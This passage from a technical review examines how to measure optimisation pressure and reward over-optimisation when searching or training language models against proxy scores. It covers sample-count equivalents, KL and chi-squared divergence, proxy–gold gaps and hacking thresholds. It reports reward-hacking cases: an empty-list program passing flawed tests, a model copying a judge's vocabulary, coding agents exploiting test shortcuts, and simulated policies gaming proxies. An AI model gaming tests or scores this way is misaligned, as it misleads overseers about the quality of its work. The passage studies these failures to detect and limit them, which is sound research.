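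Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested a similar extrapolation across prompts rather than across outputs for one prompt. They measured the probability p that each prompt would produce a bad output, converted it to −ln(−ln p), and took the ten highest values. They fitted a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceeded them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, so estimating a one-in-a-billion chance from 10,000 samples would go well beyond what they tested. They also warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

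Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of tiny models with one to four layers. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

Importance sampling did best. The main alternative splits each internal activation vector into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so that n vectors can be recombined into n² artificial ones. It still beat direct sampling. These experiments are a long way from estimating the chance that a large model writes a 1,000-token program that passes a test.

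### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one tiny probability with a product of moderate ones. With 1,000 programs, it could work like this:

1. The base model writes 1,000 programs, and their median score becomes the first threshold.
2. The procedure discards the lower half and copies the upper half to restore the population.
3. It changes the copies at random, in a way that leaves them distributed like base-model programs that score above the threshold.
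4. The new median becomes the next threshold, and the cycle repeats.

Each round halves the estimated probability. After thirty rounds it is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion, which is 30 bits of optimisation power in Yudkowsky's terms. If the changed copies behave like independent samples, the estimate's relative standard error is about √(30/1,000), or 17%. Direct sampling would need about a billion programs to produce one success.

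Evolutionary search looks almost the same but differs at step 3. When a language model receives a good program with a request to improve it, the new program doesn't come from the base model's distribution above the threshold, so we can't simply count the rounds of selection and convert them to a sample count.

Suppose only 5% of base-model programs at one level would reach the next, but asking for improvements raises this to 50%. Each round would still be counted as a halving, so after thirty rounds the estimate of w would be 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. The true w would be 0.05³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹.

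An engineer could correct for this by accepting or rejecting each change with a probability based on four quantities: the base model's probabilities for the old and new programs, and the chances of changing each into the other. The language model can compute all four, but for long programs the engineer might have to reject almost every change. The engineer could instead cut the program at a random point chosen without looking at the program, have the base model rewrite everything after the cut, and keep the result only if it is above the threshold. This preserves the right distribution, but early lines rarely change, so the population can get stuck with only a few different beginnings.

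Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to internal activations instead of text, on the same benchmark as Wu and Hilton. The method's random changes to the activations preserve a fitted approximation of their distribution, so it is unbiased only if the approximation is right. They traced some severe underestimates to errors in the approximation's tails. The method was generally more accurate than recombining activations, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

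### Objections to the count

Uncertainty about the tail matters less on a log scale. The estimates of 100 million and 26 billion in the extrapolation example differ by a factor of 256, but they correspond to 18 and 24 nats. From either estimate, an engineer could conclude that ordinary sampling would almost never reach the score, but the two are too far apart for close comparisons between tasks.

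The equivalent number of samples is finite for every solution, because the base model never gives one a probability of exactly zero. This addresses another objection, that the base model would never produce some solutions, though the number may be too large to mean much in practice. Researchers can sometimes estimate it without finding a single solution. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Finding a text that gives a particular result is infeasible, but the chance of getting that result is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. If a task asks for a text whose scrambled version starts with 40 zero bits, w is about 2⁻⁴⁰. Most programming tasks have no such shortcut, so the report should give a lower bound, such as "more than 3,300".

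Ties at the top score cause a different problem. If half of the base model's functions pass all ten tests, the score-matched count for a perfect result is 2, no matter how much search produced it. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave the extreme example of an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. It gets at most one bit of credit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure.

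Adding a tie-breaker such as speed would help, but it changes what the search is optimising. Ties also cause problems for the divergence-matched count. A deterministic search might return one rare passing program with a divergence of 105 nats. The formula gives an n of about 10⁴⁶, but if half the outputs tie for first place, no n would match that divergence, because the divergence of best-of-n levels off at ln 2.

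The most serious weakness is that two searches with the same proxy score for the same prompt always have the same score-matched count. If the empty-list trick and a fast, correct sorting function get equal scores, they get the same count, even if the base model writes one of them a million times as often as the other.

A defender can reply that the score-matched count measures how hard the score was to reach, and that drift should be measured with the divergence-matched count. That is reasonable, but the divergence-matched count requires the KL divergence, so an engineer using evolutionary search must still estimate the quantity that the sample count was supposed to avoid.

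## The case for measuring the gap between proxy and true scores

Unlike the score-matched count, the proxy–gold gap can distinguish the empty-list trick from a correct sorting function with the same proxy score. If a flawed test gives both a proxy score of 1, the correct function has a gap of 0 because its gold score is also 1, while the trick has a gap of 1 because its gold score is 0.

The argument for measuring the gap is that it directly measures the problem, which is the average error in the proxy scores of the outputs the search returned. KL divergence uses neither score, so two searches can have the same divergence and very different gaps.

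With the three sorting functions from the first section, a search that always returns the built-in sort has a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. A search that returns the empty list 18% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model has the same divergence. If the test passes everything except the buggy loop, the gap between proxy and true scores is 0 for the first search and 0.18 for the second.

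*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a prompt edit in a production system raised the rate at which a judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model started using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system got no better at identifying defects.

### Gap and harm

Subtracting one score from the other only makes sense if both use the same scale. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every proxy score creates a gap of that size but doesn't change which outputs win. Subtracting the base model's gap removes this error, though Wahi still recommends reporting the two scores separately.

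The gap can also grow while the outputs get better. Suppose the proxy score of an output is its rank between 0 and 1, and the gold score is the same, except that the top 1% of outputs are exploits with a gold score of 0. The density of the selected rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹, then gives these averages for best-of-n:

| n | KL formula (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
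| 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.990 | 0.359 | 0.631 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.00004 | 0.999 |

From n = 1 to n = 10, the gap grows almost tenfold, but the gold score also rises from 0.49 to 0.81. Best-of-10 outputs are therefore much better than the base model's, though by less than their proxy scores suggest. By n = 100, the outputs are worse than the base model's. So the gap measures how much the proxy score overstates quality, and a falling gold score shows that the search has gone too far.

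### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Most of the evidence comes from work by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much for so many measurements. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labelled as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated the answers.

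To get a common scale, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the base model's answers averaged zero. They also gave the gold scores a variance of 1 and rescaled each proxy to fit the gold model's confidence on the validation set.

They then optimised each proxy in two ways, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R closely followed these curves:

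best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how fast over-optimisation cancels the gains. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times the d of its peak, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond those points, the formulas predict worse answers than the base model's.

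Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, only after choosing the formula, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and α and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the highest gold score each proxy could reach. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the model that generated the answers mattered little. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

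These curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much noisier. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would consider the sponge a better answer, so the gold score was wrong here too.

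### Why KL divergence failed as a common scale

Reinforcement learning needed a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it also reached a far higher divergence before its gold score began to fall. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the model produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, compared with the logarithm of n for best-of-n.

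Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods of optimisation. A method can add divergence by drifting in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the true score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding very little divergence.

They also found a case where the same divergence came with a larger gap. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score, so the gap grew by as much as the proxy score did. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

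"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests the proxy score as an alternative scale to KL divergence, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning both maximise it. The two methods look much more alike in the paper's plot of gold score against proxy score. Using the proxy score also needs no extra computation, because every tree, beam or evolutionary search already computes it.

The match wasn't exact. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a formula that predicted the proxy score well. And they compared only two methods, leaving beam search to future work. (A later section covers the gaps that researchers have since observed under sequential search.)

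A more basic limit is that proxy scores from different scorers aren't comparable. Passing 90% of an easy set of tests takes less optimisation than passing 90% of a hard set. With ten tests, the score also can't rise above ten passes, although further search can still move from genuine solutions to exploits.

### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of K or ln M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

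Their model has a large pool of answers whose gold scores are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one of which uses K. By a standard inequality, for any t > 0, the gain under the search is at most K/t plus a term that depends only on t and the base model. For normal scores, that term is tσ²/2. The sum is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2K).

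The bound from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that was not compared gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is therefore the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which averages at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large K and M, a search can come within a factor of √2 of this upper bound. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers ranks them completely, and the search can pick the best of a random subset.

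With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, ln(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so divergence beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the limit above 4.2σ. Doubling that limit would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

This means that if the average gain in proxy score is 6σ on the gold scale, at least 1.8σ of it must be gap, and an engineer can work that out without scoring the search's outputs with the gold model. But they would have to know σ and p, and p is a very stylised quantity. Real scores also may not be normal. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores were skewed for all four prompts they looked at.

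To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted curves to ten such peaks. For the smallest proxy, R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) was as follows:

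| Curve | R², exact labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| ln M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

This is strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with data, but weak evidence that it grows as the square root of ln M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, so its square root is nearly a linear function of ln M. The square-root form still fit significantly better than ln M for the two larger proxies.

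### The hacking threshold

If the gold score rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the hacking threshold. With g(u) for the average gold score at proxy rank u, the average gold score of best-of-n is the integral of g(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

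∫₀¹ g(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative below. Raising n slightly therefore makes outputs above that rank more common and the rest rarer. At the threshold value of n, the resulting gains and losses in gold score cancel. In the earlier example with exploits in the top 1%, the average gold score is n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹, which reaches its maximum at both n = 9 and n = 10.

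Two relatives of best-of-n have similar conditions. Soft best-of-n has a setting for how strongly it favours high scores, and its threshold is where the proxy and gold scores stop being correlated among the selected outputs. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the proxy score it reaches.

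Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, the average gold score has at most one turning point. The score could therefore rise and then fall, but it could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They nevertheless call the rise and fall inevitable, and a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeats this claim.

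Even that claim is too strong as stated, because the theorem allows any bounded gold score. Suppose the top 1% are exploits as before, except that the top 0.001% are excellent, with a gold score of 1. The average gold score is then 0.81 at n = 10, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 1,000,000, so it changes direction twice. An engineer who finds a peak at small n therefore can't be sure that a much larger search would do worse. For best-of-n, the original claim does hold if g(u) changes direction only once.

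Finding the threshold requires gold scores. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, solves the condition numerically from a set of outputs with both scores, which they describe as a one-time calibration. In one test, they made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. At n of about 50 and above, well-tuned soft best-of-n had a gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy conflicted with the gold score everywhere, the best setting was not to search.

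### Bounding the gap before the search

The density-ratio limit gives another way to get ahead of the problem. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the proxy and gold scores over the base model's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable, so the average squared difference over its outputs is at most n × ε². It follows that

gap ≤ √n × ε

In the example with exploits in the top 1%, ε is about 0.1. At n = 10, the bound is 0.31 and the true gap is 0.095. At n = 100, the bound is 1.0 and the true gap is 0.63. Estimating ε requires gold scores only for ordinary outputs, which can be collected before any search. But if the exploit has a base probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. The bound is also too loose to be useful for many sequential searches. With 16 candidates for each of eight blocks, the density ratio can reach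 16⁸, which makes the bound 65,536 × ε.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses this argument to compare best-of-n with an ideal method. The ideal method's coverage, C, is its density ratio averaged over its own outputs, so C is low if the base model often writes good answers. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

C/n + √n × ε

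With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.19 at n = 160 but 1.0 at n = 10,000. The paper constructs problems where the loss actually grows like √n × ε, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof. According to the paper, the n at which harm begins may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual prompts.

The paper's "pessimistic" method replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared one, which penalizes large density ratios more heavily. It multiplies each output's base probability by (proxy score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. The weight therefore grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

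The flawed test gave the built-in sort 0.8, the buggy loop 0.4 and the empty list 1.0. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, the empty list's probability rose from 1% to 9%. Under the chi-squared penalty with the same β, it rose to only 3.4%, and the average proxy score was nearly the same, 0.81 instead of 0.82. However many samples the method draws, its performance never falls below a guaranteed level that depends on β.

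Best-of-8,192 lowered a small model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 5.6% with the weakest of four proxies, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest proxy, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic method's 12.4%. The comparison favors the pessimistic method because it used the best β for each task, while best-of-n used a fixed n.

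Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound for best-of-n that doesn't grow with n. As n becomes very large, the shortfall is at most

(largest error on any output) × ( √(1/P₁) + √(1/P₂) )

where P₁ is the base model's probability of writing an output with the top proxy score, and P₂ is the same for the top gold score. This is reassuring only if the proxy is nearly right everywhere. If the empty list has the top proxy score, P₁ is 0.01 and the largest error is 1, so the bound is above 10 on a scale where the worst possible shortfall is 1.

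Their bound for soft best-of-n replaces the largest error with a milder average, but adds a term that grows as the selection gets softer. If the proxy is bad enough, soft best-of-n can have the better bound. In their experiment, which used a language model as the gold judge, large n hurt best-of-n when the proxy was weak. The 2026 conference version by Aminian and colleagues also reports that softening helps most when the proxy is poor.

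### Where a gold score could come from

The main objection to measuring the gap is that engineers rarely have a gold score. If they did, they would usually search on it directly. Any gold score they can compute is also a proxy, as the pothole answer showed.

One reply is that the gold score only has to be better than the proxy and hidden from the search. It can be too slow or expensive to run on every candidate, as long as it can be run on a few final outputs. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for coding agents. The agents see tests of individual features, such as single database commands, and the hidden tests combine those features. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the complexity of the task.

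Hidden tests can share the flaws of visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three cases where a coding agent used a shortcut that passed both sets of tests without solving the general problem. Its researchers also reviewed by hand every problem their automatic methods flagged.

Human audits of this kind are slow, but a small random sample can be enough to estimate an average. If people check 100 outputs from a search and find none bad, the failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. This won't rule out rare disasters, and it doesn't help if the reviewers are fooled as well.

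For open-ended answers, a panel of strong models can judge in place of people. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy lists of criteria. One model was the judge during training, and three stronger models formed the hidden panel. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a strong training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

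However, the panel used the same criteria as the training judge. When strong judges rated the answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model's answers, even over those of a model trained with the strong judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports this preference on 78.4% of prompts. Whether training appeared to help or harm therefore depended on the choice of gold score. The same review describes an experiment in which a model trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the gold judge.

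An ensemble of proxies avoids the need for a gold score, because disagreement between the proxies is a sign of error. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. Ensembles work best when the proxies make different mistakes. If five proxies each overrate 1% of outputs independently, all five overrate the same output once in ten billion. If they make the same mistakes, the rate could be as high as once in a hundred. Gao and colleagues warn that real reward models may be substantially correlated.

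Another objection is that the gap is known only after the search has run. This matters less when someone can safely check the output before using it, for example by running a sorting function in a sandbox. For longer searches, an engineer can score a sample after each round and stop when the gold score falls. But each decision based on the gold score makes it part of what the search selects for, so the final check needs a different evaluator.

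Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the model being trained the list of criteria, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the list. This measure estimates a KL divergence per token. Its correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. But it tracks changes in the model's weights, so it would stay constant during a search that leaves the weights fixed.

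## The case for measuring new strategies instead of new tokens

KL divergence and surprisal count every difference between token sequences, but people mostly care about what an output does. For example, renaming a sorting function's list to `zebra` changes the tokens but not how the function sorts. The fifth measure ignores wording and covers only strategy, and unlike the proxy–gold gap it needs no gold score.

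Token-based measures can overstate or understate a change in strategy. Suppose a sorting function has five variables. The base model gives each variable's usual name a probability of 0.5 and an odd name 0.001 where the variable first appears, then copies whichever name was used. Giving all five variables odd names adds 5 × ln(0.5/0.001) ≈ 31 nats of surprisal without changing how the function works.

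An edit could instead keep the usual names and change the last line from `return result` to `return []`. If the model gives those two lines probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the edit adds only 4.6 nats, but it turns the function into the empty-list exploit.

### The probability of a strategy

The base probability of a strategy s is the total probability of all the outputs that carry it out:

P(s) = Σ P(y), summed over every output y that uses s

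Measuring strategies instead of tokens corrects the earlier surprisal comparison between a sorting method the base model can write in a million ways and one it can write in only one. The first strategy has a probability of 0.01 (4.6 nats) and the second 10⁻⁶ (13.8 nats), which matches how often the model uses them.

If every output belongs to exactly one strategy, its density ratio splits into two factors. With Q for the search and P for the base model,

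Q(y)/P(y) = Q(s)/P(s) × Q(y | s)/P(y | s)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the search's outputs gives

KL between outputs = KL between strategies + average KL between wordings of the same strategy

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between strategies never exceeds the divergence between token sequences. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing outputs can't make their two distributions easier to tell apart. Here the processing replaces each output with the name of its strategy.

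The invented example below splits the built-in sort into versions with usual and odd variable names.

| Output | Base model | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sort, usual names | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Built-in sort, odd names | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Buggy loop | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Empty list | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| **KL between outputs (nats)** | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **KL between strategies (nats)** | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

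The two searches have the same KL divergence between outputs and the same average surprisal, so only the divergence between strategies distinguishes them. Search A just uses odd names more often than the base model does, while search B returns the exploit 30 times as often.

Every upper bound from the earlier sections also applies to strategies. For example, best-of-100 can't move the distribution of strategies by more than 3.6 nats. Measuring strategies also helps with some of the awkward cases. A deterministic search that always returns the same 1,000-token program has a KL divergence of 105 nats from the base model, but if the base model uses that program's strategy 70% of the time, the divergence between strategies is only 0.36 nats.

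Measuring strategies instead of tokens helps most with evolutionary search, whose KL divergence over tokens is hard to estimate because nobody knows the entropy of its outputs. With ten possible strategies, the entropy over strategies is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and an engineer can estimate it by counting strategies over a few dozen runs. The base model's probability for a rare strategy is still hard to estimate, as any small probability is.

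### Varied wording with fewer strategies

The best evidence that differences in wording are not the same as differences in strategy is from school and competition mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Two people labelled each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them.

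Two standard measures of difference, one based on shared word pairs and one on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated how much solutions differed in approach. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text because they all restate the conditions and format the answer, which hides differences in approach. Small rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach score as more different than solutions with different approaches.

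The researchers then had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the two people had agreed. They used it to test training methods that reward varied outputs. A 3-billion-parameter base model used an average of 2.30 approaches in 16 correct solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.79, and a method that rewarded varied wording reduced it to 1.52. The wording stayed varied, but about 81% of the gain in variety during training came from pairs of solutions with the same approach.

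These experiments changed the model's weights, and comparable counts for beam or evolutionary search seem to be missing. Pelleriti and colleagues found that evolved programs typically end four to six edits from the starting program, but a single edit can replace the strategy, so the number of edits doesn't show whether the search produced a new one.

### Ways to group outputs

An engineer can group short answers by meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates entropy over groups instead of texts. Across 30 combinations of tasks and older open models, this semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy.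 Mutual implication is less useful for grouping strategies, because two proofs of the same theorem reach the same conclusion even if their strategies differ.

Programs are easier to compare because we can run them. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output, but running both on a thousand random lists is a good substitute. The empty-list function differs from real sorting functions on the first non-empty list. This test puts all correct sorting functions in one group, so it can catch exploits but can't identify a new sorting algorithm. A finer method compares the programs' intermediate states as they run.

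Another option is to borrow the grid used in quality-diversity search, a form of evolutionary search that keeps the best candidate for each combination of measured features, known as behaviour descriptors. AgenticEvolve keeps an archive of this kind. An engineer could count how often the base model's programs and the search's programs fall into each cell. Counting takes little compute, but the results depend on the features. If the features are program length and number of loops, `return []` and `return sorted(x)` share a cell, even though only the second sorts its input.

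Language models can also judge whether two programs use different algorithms. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) gave six commercial models 100 pairs of solutions to programming problems and concluded that the models differed mainly in where they drew the line between a variation and a distinct algorithm. The researchers then used filters and model judges to collect 7,623 pairs of human solutions with different algorithms. When a model labelled each solution by paradigm, technique and data structure, 43% of the pairs differed in paradigm, but 9% had identical labels.

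Their results also suggest that a model's usual strategies are few enough to list. They had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 problems and estimated the effective number of different solutions. The most varied model scored 4.84, while human solutions scored 14.27. A few dozen samples may therefore reveal most of the strategies a base model ordinarily uses. But the list depends on the prompt. Jangra and Muresan cite an experiment in which irrelevant details, such as a team name or a colour theme, substantially changed which kinds of algorithm models used.

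### Adding up near-identical texts

Sampling is a slow way to estimate the total probability of a rare group of outputs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to reproduce a training passage with a few small changes. More than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens, so nobody can add up all their probabilities. If the total is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

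Their method uses the older kind of beam search, which follows the model's own probabilities:

1. The search keeps up to 20 beginnings and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable results and repeats until the last token.
3. At the last token it keeps all 800 texts, whose exact probabilities it knows.
4. It discards the texts that differ too much from the passage and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

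The sum may omit some texts but never includes extra ones, so it is a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability. Calculating it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 0.14, but the texts within five edits of it had a total probability of at least 0.72.

To use this method for strategies, an engineer could replace the edit count in the last step with a check on what each finished program does. Cooper and colleagues rescale the 40 tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. Without that rescaling, the method's sum is a lower bound on the base model's own probability, so it could show that a strategy is fairly common but never that it is rare.

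The method works best when a few texts hold most of the probability, as with memorised passages. It would work badly for the sorting method with a million equally likely wordings, because 800 of them have a combined probability of only 8 × 10⁻⁶, out of a total of 0.01.

### Actions and the states they lead to

Systems that act over many steps raise a similar question: whether to measure drift by comparing their actions or the results of those actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared the two in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, a trusted way of acting, and call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true score in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true score than the base policy had.

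They trained systems with reinforcement learning in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. Without a penalty for drift, a car stopped on the on-ramp for good, so that traffic on the highway could speed past.
- In a pandemic simulator, the system set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the system gave insulin. The proxy put the cost of insulin first, and the true score measured the patient's health.
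- In a text task, a small language model wrote answers for a small reward model, and a larger reward model supplied the true score.
- In a grid game about watering tomatoes, standing in one particular spot made all the tomatoes look watered.

The clearest example comes from the diabetes simulator, where one policy chose almost the same doses as the base policy but tended to give slightly less insulin. Its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the difference in actions was tiny, while a penalty on the difference in glucose levels would have been large.

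This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns the total divergence over all the actions, while the action penalty uses an average per decision. With the discounting used in these simulators, the total can be 100 times the average, so 0.02 nats per decision allows 2 nats of divergence between states.

The table gives the median true score over five runs, where higher is better. "States" here means pairs of a state and the action taken in it.

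| Penalty for drift | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Text | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL, states | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared, states | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.2 |
| Base policy itself | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |

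Penalties on states beat penalties on actions in all four environments where the two differ, by a wide margin in the glucose environment. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. Each result uses the penalty weight that was best on the true score, which an engineer without access to that score couldn't have picked. But the state penalties also tended to work over a wider range of weights.

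Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does. A density ratio of 30 contributes ln 30 = 3.4 to the KL average and 29 to the chi-squared average. At a ratio of 3,000, the contributions are 8 and 2,999. In the text task, another model compared the trained systems' answers with the original model's. Systems trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run, while in one run with the KL penalty the trained system won only 12%.

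Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true scores under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of its own score. If the new policy only does things that the base policy sometimes does, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

To prove this, we rescale both scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true score doesn't explain, proxy − r × true, then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of size χ² can raise the average of that part by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the result. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 is too small to guarantee any true gain.

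If the scores depend only on the state, the guarantee can use the divergence between states and ignore the actions. The same proof works for strategies. If both of a program's scores depend only on its strategy, the engineer can use the chi-squared divergence between strategies, which is never larger than the divergence between texts. Renaming variables then no longer weakens the guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average difference in actions can give such a guarantee. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of permanently leaving a good state, and the new policy doubles that chance. Going from 1% to 2% is a difference of 0.004 nats per decision, but it cuts the time spent in the good state by a third.

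In plain text generation, the total KL divergence is the same for actions and states, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Grouping texts by strategy makes the two divergences differ, because many texts can share a strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues also expect them to differ when language models use tools or hold long conversations.

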